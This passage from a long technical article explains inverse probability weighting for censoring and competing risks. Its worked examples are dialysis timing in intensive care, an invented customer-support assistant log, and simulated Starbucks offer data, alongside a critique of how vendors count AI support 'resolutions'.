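Under "start below 7.0", the analyst loses the copies of patients whose doctors started dialysis sooner, and those doctors may have had good reason to worry. The remaining copies are therefore not typical, so the analyst has to give more weight to those that resemble the lost ones.

Let $e_{ij}$ be the probability that patient $i$ starts dialysis on day $j$, given no dialysis before then and the facts recorded so far, $L_{ij}$. A logistic regression fitted to all the patient-days together can estimate it:

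$$\log\frac{e_{ij}}{1-e_{ij}} = \alpha_j + \beta^{\top} L_{ij}.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ lets the chance of starting vary by day, and the coefficients $\beta$ describe how it depends on each recorded fact. For a rule $g$, the probability that the patient's treatment agrees with the rule on day $j$ is then

$$p^g_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1-e_{ij} & \text{if the rule says wait,}\\ e_{ij} & \text{if the rule says start,}\\ 1 & \text{if dialysis has already started in line with the rule.}\end{cases}$$

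A copy still on its rule on day $k$ gets the weight

$$W^g_{ik} = \prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{p^g_{ij}}.$$

The team's methods paper works this out for one patient, whose probabilities of complying on three successive days are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.4.

| Day | Probability of complying that day | Accumulated probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 / 0.99 = 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 | 1 / 0.9405 = 1.06 |
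| 3 | 0.40 | 0.9405 × 0.40 = 0.3762 | 1 / 0.3762 = 2.66 |

The paper gives the last weight as 2.67, presumably because the probabilities were rounded. On day 3 only 40% of similar patients would still comply, so this patient's copy now represents the patient and about 1.7 others whose copies are gone.

Each factor is an importance weight for one day's decision, and a copy that departs from its rule gets a weight of 0. If the target policy chose at random, each numerator would be the policy's probability of that day's decision instead of 1.

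Because the weights multiply, long sequences of decisions can make the estimate unreliable. The problem is limited in Ghent because a patient starts dialysis at most once and waiting is nearly certain on most days. But if an assistant picks between two replies with equal probability at each of ten turns, and the target policy always prescribes one of them, only about one conversation in 1,024 will match the target policy throughout, and it will have a weight of 1,024.

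A standard check on the weights is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i W_i)^2 / \sum_i W_i^2$. If ten copies have a weight of 1 and an eleventh has a weight of 20, the effective sample size is 900/410, or about 2.2, so the eleven copies carry about as much information as two equally weighted ones. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (Noma, 2026) presents software that includes this check and can truncate large weights. Truncation makes the estimate less noisy but biases it, because the capped copies no longer fully represent the patients who dropped out.

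Two other papers address the same weakness. *Risk-set reconstruction balance* (2026) proposes diagnostics for artificial censoring in analyses of this kind. *From Cumulative Weights to Marginal Density Ratios* (2026) compares ten estimators, some of which use density ratios instead of the accumulated weights.

### From weights to a risk of death

With the weights in hand, the analyst estimates two hazards for each day, one for death and one for discharge. Let $R^g_{ik}$ be 1 if patient $i$ is in the unit at the start of day $k$ and the copy for rule $g$ has complied up to and including that day's decision. Let $y_{ik}$ be 1 if the patient dies in the unit that day, and $x_{ik}$ be 1 if the patient leaves alive. The weighted hazards are

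$$\hat h^{Y}_k(g) = \frac{\sum_i R^g_{ik} W^g_{ik}\, y_{ik}}{\sum_i R^g_{ik} W^g_{ik}}, \qquad \hat h^{D}_k(g) = \frac{\sum_i R^g_{ik} W^g_{ik}\, x_{ik}}{\sum_i R^g_{ik} W^g_{ik}}.$$

The probability of being alive and still in the unit after day $k$ is

$$\hat S_k(g) = \prod_{j=1}^{k}\left[1-\hat h^{Y}_j(g)-\hat h^{D}_j(g)\right], \qquad \hat S_0(g)=1,$$

and the cumulative incidence of death by day $t$ is

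$$\hat F_g(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{t}\hat S_{k-1}(g)\,\hat h^{Y}_k(g).$$

This is the weighted Aalen-Johansen estimator, which replaces the head counts in the unweighted version with weighted totals. Suppose 70% of patients are still in the unit after day 2, and the copies at risk on day 3 have a total weight of 2,000. If deaths that day have a total weight of 40 and departures have a total weight of 200, the hazards are 0.02 for death and 0.10 for leaving. Day 3 then adds 0.70 × 0.02 = 1.4 percentage points to the cumulative incidence of death, and 0.70 × 0.88 = 61.6% of patients remain.

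Young and colleagues write the estimator differently, placing each interval's exits before its deaths. Their hazard of death therefore applies only to patients who did not exit in that interval, and they multiply it by the probability of not exiting. The two versions give the same answer if each patient's weight stays constant within the interval.

Comparing two rules by $\hat F_g(30)$ estimates the total effect, so a rule could score well partly because patients leave the unit sooner under it, including some who later die on a ward. The two outcomes Morzywołek and colleagues state, deaths in the unit and the number of patients who start dialysis, would not show this.

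### Why ordinary adjustment fails

Weighting takes more work than adjusting for how sick each patient is with regression, but regression has a problem with treatment-confounder feedback. Today's treatment changes how sick the patient is tomorrow, which affects both the next treatment decision and the chance of death. Rop, Maposa and colleagues (2025), in *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies*, give the example of HIV care before 2016, when doctors started antiretroviral drugs once a patient's count of CD4 immune cells fell below a threshold, and the drugs then raised the count.

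Suppose dialysis today lowers the chance of severe acidosis tomorrow from 60% to 20%. Of the patients with severe acidosis tomorrow, 50% will die, compared with 10% of the others, whether or not they had dialysis today. Then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18% of patients who get dialysis today die, against 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34% of those who don't, so dialysis saves 16 lives per 100 patients. But a regression that adjusts for tomorrow's acidosis compares patients with the same acidosis and shows no benefit, because dialysis saves lives only by reducing acidosis. *Addressing missing data in the estimation of time‐varying treatments* describes this as blocking the treatment's effect through the confounder.

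Leaving acidosis out would confound the effect of tomorrow's dialysis, because acidosis also affects whether doctors give it. But adjusting for acidosis can create a false association. A patient who is severely acidotic despite dialysis may have a worse underlying illness than one who is equally acidotic without it. If the record doesn't show that illness, dialysis can look harmful among patients with the same acidosis. As *Common Methods for Handling Missing Data in Marginal Structural Models* notes, standard regression fails here even when it adjusts for both past treatment and past confounders.

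Weighting avoids the problem because it uses each day's acidosis only to predict that day's treatment decision. The analyst never compares deaths among patients with the same later acidosis, so the estimated effect still includes any effect dialysis has by reducing acidosis. An assistant's log has the same feedback if the first reply affects the user's frustration after the second, and that frustration affects both the third reply and whether the user leaves.

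### Pooling similar rules

When the analyst estimates each rule separately, a rule that few patients happened to follow gets a noisy estimate. The Ghent team's alternative is a dynamic-regime marginal structural model, which pools the weighted copies from all the rules and assumes that similar rules have similar hazards. For rules of the form "start below pH $x$", a simple version is

$$\log\frac{h^{Y}_k(x)}{1-h^{Y}_k(x)} = \gamma_k + \delta_1 x + \delta_2 x^2,$$

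where $\gamma_k$ varies by day, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ describe how the hazard of death changes with the threshold. A matching model for discharge has its own coefficients, and the two fitted hazards go into a cumulative incidence as before. The estimate for a threshold of 7.05 then draws on patients who followed the rules for 7.0 and 7.1. If the real risk changes abruptly at some threshold, though, the smooth curve will miss it.

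In the separate estimates, multiplying every weight on a given day by the same number doesn't change the hazards, because the number cancels out. In the pooled model, it changes how much each rule and day counts, so analysts can choose multipliers that reduce noise. The copies of one patient are not independent, since they share that patient's outcome. Noma's package handles this with a bootstrap that resamples the original patients and keeps each patient's copies together.

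### Picking a winner

Morzywołek and colleagues compared 81 rules. Each rule has a potassium threshold (6.0, 6.5 or 7.0 mEq/l) and a pH threshold (7.0, 7.1 or 7.2), and both can differ between patients who produce very little urine and other patients. Under every rule, dialysis also starts if urine output stays very low for about a day or longer.

The best of 81 estimates probably looks good partly by chance. The confidence interval for the winning rule implies a standard error of about 0.56 percentage points. If all 81 rules were equally good and had independent errors of that size, the apparent winner would typically look about 1.4 points better than it was. The real bias should be smaller, because the rules share most of their patients and so most of their errors.

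Cross-validation measures this kind of overoptimism. The team divides the patients into five groups, finds the best rule using four of them, and estimates mortality under that rule in the fifth. They repeat this with each group held out in turn. Different rounds may pick different rules, so the result describes how well the selection procedure works on new patients, not how well any one rule works. Cross-validation does not correct for unmeasured confounding, which would distort all five groups in the same way.

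| | Methods paper (4,769 patients) | Clinical paper (5,622 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day mortality, usual care | 12.43% | 12.7% (95% interval 11.9 to 13.6) |
| 30-day mortality, best rule | 10.85% | 10.5% (9.5 to 11.7) |
| Same, cross-validated | | 10.7% |
| Patients starting dialysis, usual care | | 471 (430 to 511) |
| Patients starting dialysis, best rule | | 475 (342 to 572) |

In the methods paper, the best rule starts dialysis when pH falls below 7.05. The results for the other rules and all the intervals appear only in graphs. In the clinical paper, the best rule starts dialysis when potassium reaches 7.0, when urine output stays very low, or when pH falls below 7.2 in patients with low urine output or below 7.0 in other patients. It lowers estimated mortality by 2.2 points, with an interval of 1.3 to 3.8, and cross-validation reduces that estimate by only 0.2 points. Rules that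 start dialysis at lower potassium levels put many more patients on dialysis without improving survival.

### Whether the records hold enough

The estimates assume no unmeasured confounding. Morzywołek and colleagues think this is reasonable in intensive care, where staff constantly monitor patients and the hospital's system stores data from monitors, ventilators and laboratories in real time. Their analysis used richer records than most hospital studies have, covering potassium, pH, creatinine, fluid intake and output, oxygen measurements, a daily severity score and any order limiting treatment.

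But doctors also look at the patient, and may delay dialysis when they see signs of recovery that no monitor picks up. If the patient then survives, the analysis attributes the survival to the delay. That would favor rules that start dialysis late, which is roughly what the study found for potassium. The bias could also run the other way if doctors withhold dialysis from patients they expect to die. And because the analysis treats dialysis as a once-a-day decision, it may miss a sudden decline that led a doctor to start treatment later the same day.

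The propensity model can also be wrong even if nothing is missing. The Ghent model gives each recorded fact a separate effect, so it would miss a doctor's tendency to react to low pH mainly when urine output is also low. Weighting has no outcome model to compensate for this error. Rop and colleagues found that inverse weighting was still the most common method in recent studies of treatments that change over time (64.3%), while targeted maximum likelihood estimation, which is doubly robust, was less common (14.3%).

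The size of the estimated benefit is another reason for doubt. A reduction of 2.2 percentage points among 5,622 patients means about 124 fewer deaths. The rule can only help patients who would get dialysis under usual care, the rule or both, and there are at most 471 + 475 = 946 of them. The rule would have to prevent at least 13 deaths for every 100 patients whose treatment it could affect, or about 8 at the low end of the interval.

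Randomized trials suggest that timing matters much less. *Timing of initiation of renal replacement therapy in acute kidney injury* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) pooled 18 trials with 2,856 patients and found a risk ratio for death of 0.98 (0.89 to 1.08) for early against delayed dialysis. The trials didn't test the Ghent thresholds, so they don't refute the result, but they make it more likely that some of the estimated benefit comes from confounding.

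Results were less stable in a study using rich records from another hospital. *The early bird in renal rescue* (She, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) applied copying, censoring and weighting to 7,607 patients at a Boston hospital. Early dialysis appeared to cut the hazard of death within 30 days by about a third (hazard ratio 0.649, 0.504 to 0.835), but it appeared to shorten survival when a different survival model was fitted to the same patients. The paper includes blood pH in its model of death but doesn't list it among the variables used to calculate the weights. If doctors started dialysis because of low pH, the weights left out one of the main reasons for treatment.

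The Ghent unit's protocols require doctors to try drugs and other measures before dialysis, so almost no patients in the data went straight to dialysis. Morzywołek and colleagues say this failure of positivity prevents them from telling whether immediate dialysis would be better than trying diuretics first. They regard the best rule among the thresholds they could compare as a hypothesis and call for a randomized trial at several hospitals.

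## A customer-support assistant worked through with numbers

The Ghent team knew how every patient's stay ended, because a hospital records whether people die or go home. A company that runs a customer-support assistant often knows much less. Many users stop typing, and the company has to decide how to interpret that.

Intercom sells a support assistant called Fin. Its documentation defines a resolution as a conversation in which the customer, after Fin's last answer, either confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an "assumed resolution" and charges the business using Fin $0.99 for either. A conversation that a frustrated customer abandons also counts as resolved, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more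 help.

A conversation can still count as a resolution after a human colleague replies. Intercom's staff told customers otherwise at an event in May 2025, then corrected themselves after bosbeest (2025) raised the matter on the company's forum in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. Intercom's research post *Was that helpful?* describes the resolution rate as the main measure of Fin's performance and notes that detecting resolutions accurately directly affects revenue.

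If Fin's last message was a clarifying question, however, Intercom records silence as abandonment and charges nothing. That seems fair for billing, but it makes the resolution rate a poor guide to whether an assistant should ask first. Suppose 30 of every 100 users leave after the first message, whatever it is. They add 30 percentage points to the resolution rate if that message is an answer, and nothing if it is a question.

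Intercom reported that resolution rates rose by up to 17 percentage points for some customers when Fin began asking about vague requests instead of guessing. If Intercom defined resolutions then as it does now, the gains came despite this disadvantage. But that figure describes the best cases, and an average would be more useful.

Other vendors define resolution differently. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) distinguishes "verified" resolutions, where further signals confirm a complete and satisfactory outcome, from "contained" ones, where the AI agent handled the request without human involvement or follow-up. Zendesk's automated resolution rate included only verified resolutions until May 2026 and now includes both, so it can rise with no change in the service. Zendesk still bills only for verified resolutions. It is also relabeling up to two years of past conversations,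 so analysts have good reason to keep the raw events as well as the vendor's labels.

According to Microsoft's metrics guide, Copilot Studio, a tool for building assistants, sorts silent users into two groups. A session counts as resolved if the user didn't respond and the agent's logic classified it as a success. It counts as abandoned if it ended after 60 minutes of inactivity with no resolution or escalation. The resolution and abandonment rates cover only "engaged" sessions, which exclude people who quit right after the greeting. If a new greeting drives users away, the denominator doesn't include them.

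In *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025) studied support chats staffed by people. They looked for customers who wrote while waiting in a queue and never wrote again after an agent picked up. Such customers accounted for an average of 22% of conversations across 17 companies, ranging from 3% to 70%. Some had left, while others had read the agent's reply and said nothing. As far as Castellanos and colleagues know, companies count both groups as served.

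At one American telecommunications company, the researchers read 650 of these conversations, labeled each by hand and used the labels to build a classifier. The company's records showed 5.1% of customers abandoning the queue, but the classifier's estimate was 17.7%, and the hand labels alone imply about 16.7%. The customers who left had also waited longer than the company believed, 15.9 minutes on average instead of 7.3. These rates probably don't carry over to an AI assistant, which answers at once, but a company could label its own silent conversations in the same way.

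### Sorting the exits

Before choosing an estimator, the analyst has to decide what each kind of ending means for the outcome. In the table below, "this service" refers to the assistant alone, and both outcomes have a two-day deadline.

| How the conversation ends | If the outcome is "solved in this service" | If the outcome is "solved at all" |
|---|---|---|
| The user confirms a solution | Outcome | Outcome |
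| The user gives up | Competing exit | Lost to view |
| The assistant passes the user to a human agent | Competing exit | Lost to view, unless the analyst has the agent's records |
| The company bans the user | Competing exit | Lost to view |
| The record stops | Lost to view | Lost to view |

The table applies Young and colleagues' definition of censoring. Giving up hides the answer only to the second question.

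The Ghent study treated discharge as a competing exit, but Díaz, Hoffman and Hejazi (2022) treated it as loss to follow-up in *Causal survival analysis under competing risks using longitudinal modified treatment policies*, because they couldn't tell whether patients developed acute kidney injury after going home. They studied about 3,300 COVID-19 patients in New York, with death as the competing exit.

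The reply policy can cause bans. If a curt reply provokes users into abuse and the company bans them, an analyst who drops banned users from the data hides some of the harm the reply caused.

Giving up is the hardest exit to identify, since a user who goes quiet on Monday evening may be back on Tuesday morning. A 60-minute timeout is too short to show that a user has left for good. It can also be unclear when the user left. Castellanos and colleagues had to build a separate algorithm to estimate customers' patience because they knew only that a silent customer had left sometime before the agent noticed.

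### Weights for a random policy

The estimator in *On Estimation and Cross-validation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Competing Risks* scores fixed rules, but a reply policy may be random. For example, a company might want its assistant to ask a clarifying question in a random half of all conversations. Díaz and colleagues give weights for random policies.

Divide the conversation into periods. In each period $j$ the assistant replies, the record may stop, the user may give up, and the assistant may solve the problem, in that order. Let $h_j$ be everything recorded before reply $a_j$, and let $v_j$ be the probability, given $h_j$ and $a_j$, that the record survives the period. A conversation still in view in period $k$ gets the weight

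$$W_k = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\pi_e(a_j \mid h_j)}{\pi_0(a_j \mid h_j)} \times \frac{1}{v_j},$$

and a conversation that is lost to view gets a weight of zero from then on.

Suppose the deployed assistant asks a clarifying question with probability 0.2 at each turn, and the target policy would ask one with probability 0.5. Each question multiplies the conversation's weight by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each direct answer multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. A conversation with a question followed by a direct answer gets a weight of 2.5 × 0.625 = 1.56. If its record had an 80% chance of surviving both turns, the weight rises to 1.56/0.8 = 1.95.

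To see why this works, consider one particular course of events through period $k$. Let $p_0$ be the probability of the user's opening situation, and let $p_j$ be the probability of what the user does and what happens to the problem in period $j$, given the history and the reply. The probability that this course of events appears in the log with its record intact is

$$p_0 \prod_{j=1}^{k} \pi_0(a_j \mid h_j)\, v_j\, p_j.$$

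Multiplying by $W_k$ cancels every $\pi_0$ and every $v_j$, which leaves

$$p_0 \prod_{j=1}^{k} \pi_e(a_j \mid h_j)\, p_j.$$

This is the probability of the same course of events if the target policy chose the replies and no record ever stopped. So, on average, the weighted log contains each course of events as often as the target policy would produce it. The weighted counts of users still waiting, giving up and getting a solution are correct, and so are the hazards calculated from them. The Aalen-Johansen formula from the dialysis study turns those hazards into the target policy's cumulative incidence.

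The cancellation depends on positivity and no unmeasured confounding. The second assumption guarantees that the $p_j$ are the same regardless of which policy chose the reply or whether the record survived.

Díaz and colleagues also consider policies that modify what the doctor, or here the assistant, was about to do. One such policy would randomly replace half of the assistant's clarifying questions with direct answers. Where the assistant now asks with probability 0.2, a question gets a factor of 0.5 and a direct answer gets 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. In situations where the assistant never asks, the modified policy never asks either, so the missing questions cause no positivity problem. But we then can't use the log to estimate the effect of asking more often in those situations.

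In their COVID-19 study, the modification delayed each patient's first day on a ventilator by one day, which they estimated would reduce kidney injury. Their estimator is doubly robust within each period, so the outcome model can be wrong in one period and the weights in another.

### An invented support log

This example uses an invented log of 1,000 conversations, 500 about easy problems and 500 about hard ones. The deployed assistant asked a clarifying question first with probability 0.2 on easy problems and 0.6 on hard ones, so it asked one in 100 easy conversations and 300 hard ones. The company wants to know how many problems the assistant would solve within two days if it always asked first.

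The other 600 conversations began with a direct answer, so they get a weight of zero. We assume both policies behave identically after the first reply, so later replies contribute a factor of 1. We also assume the company has correctly identified which silent users gave up.

| | Easy problems, question first | Hard problems, question first |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 300 |
| Day 1: lost to view | 20 | 30 |
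| Day 1: gave up | 8 | 81 |
| Day 1: solved | 36 | 63 |
| Day 2: gave up | 9 | 42 |
| Day 2: solved | 18 | 28 |
| Still open after day 2 | 9 | 56 |

The assistant solved 145 of the 400 problems, 140 users gave up, 50 records stopped, and 65 conversations were still open. A hasty analyst could report any of three success rates.

| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 83.8% | (145 + 140 + 50) / 400 | How many of these conversations had ended for any reason? |
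| 36.3% | 145 / 400 | How many of them have a recorded solution? |
| 41.4% | 145 / 350 | How many of those with complete records have a solution? |

If the company counted every exit as a success, its dashboard would show a success rate of 83.8%, which would look excellent even though more than a third of these users gave up.

In the 36.3% figure, every lost conversation counts as a failure. The figure also overrepresents hard problems, which make up three quarters of the conversations with a question but only half of all conversations.

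Dropping the lost conversations skews the mix slightly further, because easy conversations were lost twice as often as hard ones. Even for the mix in these 400 conversations, the correct estimate would be 42.2%, not 41.4%.

The weights correct both issues. On easy problems, the assistant asked with probability 0.2 and 80% of the records remained, so each remaining conversation gets a weight of 1/0.2 × 1/0.8 = 6.25. On hard problems, the weight is 1/0.6 × 1/0.9 = 1.85. No records stopped on day 2, so the weights stay the same.

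| Weighted totals | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| In view on day 1 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Gave up on day 1 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Solved on day 1 | 225 | 116.7 | 341.7 |
| Still waiting at the start of day 2 | 225 | 233.3 | 458.3 |
| Gave up on day 2 | 56.3 | 77.8 | 134.0 |
| Solved on day 2 | 112.5 | 51.9 | 164.4 |
| Still open after day 2 | 56.3 | 103.7 | 160.0 |

The top row is a useful check, because the weights should restore the original 500 easy and 500 hard problems.

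On day 1, the weighted hazard of a solution is 341.7/1,000 = 0.342 and the hazard of giving up is 0.200, which leaves 0.458 of users still waiting. On day 2, the hazard of a solution is 164.4/458.3 = 0.359. The cumulative incidence of a solution is therefore

$$0.342 + 0.458 \times 0.359 = 0.506.$$

If the assistant always asked first and users remained free to give up, it would solve an estimated 50.6% of problems within two days. By the same calculation, 33.4% of users would give up in that time and 16.0% of conversations would still be open.

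The estimate is fairly noisy. Each solved easy problem adds more than half a percentage point, and a rough 95% interval runs from 45% to 56%. To decide whether to change the policy, the company would also need to run the calculation for its current policy, using the conversations that began with a direct answer.

Weighting can't correct a badly chosen outcome. If the company counted users who gave up as successes, the same weights would give a success rate of 50.6% + 33.4% = 84.0%.

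### If nobody could give up

The company might also ask how many problems the assistant would solve if it always asked first and users could not give up. This quantity is used to calculate a direct effect, and estimating it requires treating the records of users who gave up as lost.

Of the users with easy problems, 80 were under observation on day 1 and 8 gave up. The assistant solved the problems of 36 of the remaining 72, or one half. On day 2 it solved 18 of the remaining 27, or two thirds. If no one gave up, the share solved would be 1 − 1/2 × 1/3 = 83.3%. For hard problems, the assistant solved 63 of 189 on day 1 and 28 of 84 on day 2, one third each time, so the share would be 1 − 2/3 × 2/3 = 55.6%. The average of the two shares is 69.4%.

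If the analyst ignores difficulty at this step and pools all the users who didn't give up, the weighted shares solved are 341.7/800 = 0.4271 on day 1 and 164.4/324.3 = 0.5068 on day 2. The estimate becomes 1 − 0.5729 × 0.4932 = 71.7%. That would be the right answer to the same question only if giving up were unrelated to difficulty. In this log, users with hard problems gave up more than twice as often, so those who stayed had easier problems on average than those who left.

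The error is only 2.3 points, and the analyst can correct it because the log records difficulty. If users also gave up for reasons missing from the log, such as having already tried the suggested fix, the corrected figure of 69.4% would be wrong too.

This estimate also depends on the order of events within a day. The calculation assumes that each day's users give up before the assistant solves the remaining problems. If the solutions came first, the same counts would give 56.4% instead of 69.4%, but the cumulative incidence would still be 50.6%. Real events would be mixed throughout the day, so a company that wants this estimate should divide its log into turns or minutes.

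### If the user solved it elsewhere

Suppose instead that the outcome is "solved at all", so that users who gave up are lost to view. If none of them found a solution elsewhere, the answer is 50.6%, and if all of them did, it is 84.0%. (Both figures assume that nobody with an open conversation has solved the problem elsewhere.)

An analyst who weights the remaining users to represent the ones who gave up gets 69.4% again, because the arithmetic is the same. But the result now depends on a different assumption, that users who gave up found solutions elsewhere at the same rate as similar users who stayed got them from the assistant. This means assuming, with no support from the log, that about 56% of the people who gave up solved their problem within the two days.

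Data from other channels could help, but support systems often don't connect them. An older Zendesk guide, *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, treats one user's visits over several channels as separate interactions. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, evidueMaker (2026), who was considering building a product for this purpose, asked Intercom's user forum whether anyone had matched Fin's resolutions to later emails and phone calls. Nobody replied with a measured rate of how often this happened. One user who had audited a service with about 2,000 conversations a month had typically found only a handful of resolutions where the customer was still struggling, and some of those customers had come back through another channel.

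Another user on the forum suggested matching records by customer, flagging any contact within 72 hours of a supposed resolution, repeating the check for seven days, and reading a sample to see whether the problem was the same. This would catch people who came back, and a human agent's ticket might show whether they got a solution. Users who never return may have solved the problem or stopped trying, so the company would have to ask a sample of them. If a fifth of the users who gave up had solved their problem elsewhere in time, the estimate for "solved at all" would be 50.6% + 0.2 × 33.4% = 57.3%.

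## Starbucks offers and weighting for lost follow-up

In the support-log example, the chance that a record would survive came directly from the counts for easy and hard problems. A real log has many more than two kinds of users, so the company has to estimate that chance with a model, which can be wrong. Kubota and colleagues worked out how lost records affect off-policy evaluation when there is one decision per user and one kind of event.

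Let $L$ be the time until the event and $C$ the time at which the record stops. The log shows only the earlier of the two, $T = \min(L, C)$, and which one it was. The goal is to estimate the average of $S(x,a,t)$ over contexts and the target policy's actions, where $S(x,a,t)$ is the chance that the event has not happened by time $t$ in context $x$ after action $a$. If the event is a solution, $S$ is the share of problems still unsolved at time $t$.

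Ordinary inverse propensity scoring uses an indicator, $1\{T>t\}$, that equals 1 if the record is still running at time $t$ with no event. It therefore treats a record that stopped early as though the event had happened at that moment. Let $G(t \mid x,a)$ be the chance that a record would still be running at time $t$. If $L$ and $C$ are independent among users with the same context and action, then

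$$\mathbb{E}\left[1\{T>t\} \mid x,a\right] = \Pr(L>t \mid x,a)\,\Pr(C>t \mid x,a) = S\,G.$$

The estimate is therefore the average of $SG$ under the target policy, when it should be the average of $S$. The difference is the bias:

$$\text{Bias} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,a\sim\pi_e}\left[S\,(G-1)\right].$$

The bias is never positive because $G$ is at most 1, and a longer log doesn't reduce it. If 60% of problems are still unsolved after two days and 70% of records last that long, the estimated unsolved share is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. The assistant then appears to have solved 58% of the problems, although it solved only 40%.

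Kubota and colleagues describe this bias as underestimating the policy's performance. That is right when the aim is to delay the event, as with a death or a canceled subscription, but when the event is a solution, the same bias overestimates the assistant's performance.

Adding an outcome model in the usual doubly robust way doesn't help. The estimator adds the model's predictions for the target policy's actions and subtracts its weighted predictions for the logged actions. The two cancel on average, which leaves $S(G-1)$ as before.

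### IPCW-IPS and IPCW-DR

The remedy is the weighting for lost records used in the support log, known as inverse probability of censoring weighting, or IPCW. Kubota and colleagues' simpler estimator, IPCW-IPS, divides each indicator by the estimated chance that the record would have lasted:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPCW-IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i,a_i)\,\frac{1\{T_i>t\}}{\hat G(t\mid x_i,a_i)}.$$

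In the example, each unsolved problem still in view counts 1/0.7 times, which turns 42% back into 60%. IPCW-DR adds an outcome model, $\hat S$:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPCW-DR}} = \hat V_{\text{IPCW-IPS}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left[\sum_a \pi_e(a\mid x_i)\,\hat S(x_i,a,t) - w(x_i,a_i)\,\hat S(x_i,a_i,t)\right].$$

Kubota and colleagues prove that IPCW-DR is unbiased if the censoring model $\hat G$ is right and either the propensity model or the outcome model is also right. When the propensities are correct, the two $\hat S$ terms cancel on average, so the estimator's expected value is the average of $S\,G/\hat G$. If 70% of records really last two days but the censoring model puts the figure at 80%, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.7/0.8 = 52.5% instead of 60%, even if the outcome model is perfect.

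This kind of protection is poorly suited to a company whose software chose replies at random and stored the propensities. It protects against errors in propensities the company already knows, but not against errors in the censoring model it has to fit.

### Why heavy losses add noise

When all the models are right, the variance of IPCW-IPS is given by

$$n\,\text{Var} = \mathbb{E}\left[w^2\sigma^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{Var}_{a\sim\pi_0}(wS)\right] + \text{Var}_x\left[S^{\pi_e}\right], \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{S}{G} - S^2.$$

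Here $S^{\pi_e}$ is the average of $S$ over the target policy's actions in a given context. IPCW-DR removes the middle term, which comes from randomness in the logging policy's choice of actions.

The formula for $\sigma^2$ follows from each user's contribution before importance weighting, which is $1/G$ with probability $SG$ and 0 otherwise. Its mean is $S$ and its mean square is $SG/G^2 = S/G$, so $\sigma^2$ grows roughly in proportion to $1/G$ as fewer records last and each remaining user gets more weight.

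Suppose 1,000 users have identical contexts, the target policy always asks a question, and the deployed assistant asked one with probability 0.2. Suppose also that 60% of the problems would remain unsolved after a question.

| Records still running at time t | σ² | Standard error, IPCW-IPS | Standard error, IPCW-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.24 | 5.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 50% | 0.84 | 7.5 points | 6.5 points |
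| 10% | 5.64 | 17.2 points | 16.8 points |

The outcome model cuts the standard error by almost a third when no records are lost, but hardly at all when 90% are. Kubota and colleagues report that IPCW-DR avoided the usual variance inflation in their simulations with heavy censoring. Their formula suggests this can't hold in general, because the variances of both estimators include $\sigma^2$ in full.

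### Simulated users and Starbucks customers

In the simulations, each user had ten traits and the policies chose among ten actions. Kubota and colleagues varied the size of the log from 500 to 10,000 users and the share of users whose record stopped before the event from 10% to 50%. The target policy took the best action except for a share of random choices, which they also varied from 10% to 50%. They ran each setting 100 times.

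The squared bias of the unweighted estimators stayed high however large the log was, and their error rose quickly as more records stopped early. The error of IPCW-IPS and IPCW-DR kept falling as the log grew. IPCW-DR also stayed accurate across the range of target policies. The outcome model alone had the lowest variance, but more data didn't remove its bias.

The second test used data from Starbucks's reward program. The action was one of ten promotional offers, and the event was the customer's first purchase after receiving it. Real data can't show how a customer would have responded to the other nine offers, so Kubota and colleagues had to construct much of the test.

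The customers' ages, incomes, genders and membership lengths were real, as was the logging policy, which had sent the ten offers about equally often. Kubota and colleagues constructed the purchase times. They fitted a random survival forest, a machine-learning model of event times, to 60% of the data, altered its predictions for two offers, and treated the results as the truth. For one of these offers, they raised the expected wait by half for customers over 55 with incomes above $65,000 and halved it for younger customers with such incomes. For the other, they applied a mirror-image rule to customers with lower incomes. They also constructed the target policy, which mostly sent each customer the offer that the forest predicted would bring the quickest purchase.

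They also simulated the loss of records. A record stopped after 120 hours on average, at a rate that depended on the customer's income and age. Each trial used 5,000 customers from the other 40% of the data. The goal was to estimate the average wait for a purchase, counted only until the offer expired.

| Estimator | Mean squared error | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS, ignoring lost records | 216.7 | 213.7 | 3.1 |
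| Doubly robust, ignoring lost records | 190.1 | 188.5 | 1.6 |
| Outcome model alone | 30.7 | 29.2 | 1.5 |
| IPCW-IPS | 11.8 | 1.4 | 10.5 |
| IPCW-DR | 10.7 | 4.4 | 6.4 |

The root mean squared error was 14.7 for IPS and 3.3 for IPCW-DR, presumably in hours. Almost all of the improvement came from the censoring weights. IPCW-DR had only slightly lower error than IPCW-IPS, with more bias but less variance.

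Kubota and colleagues deliberately made the fitted models too simple by restricting them to linear models of customer traits. This limited the outcome model, because the true purchase times depended on combinations of age and income. The censoring model still had the correct form, because the formula that generated the lost records was linear in age and income on the log scale. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how IPCW-DR performs when the censoring model is wrong, the one error its double robustness doesn't cover.

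The estimators differed much less when Kubota and colleagues used them to choose offers under a budget. The average wait was 38.2 under the policy learned with IPCW-DR and 39.6 under the one learned with ordinary IPS. The gap was probably small because the generated losses to follow-up depended on the customer but not on the offer. For each customer, ignoring those losses multiplies $S$ by the same $G$ for every offer, so the offer with the lowest $S$ also has the lowest $SG$.

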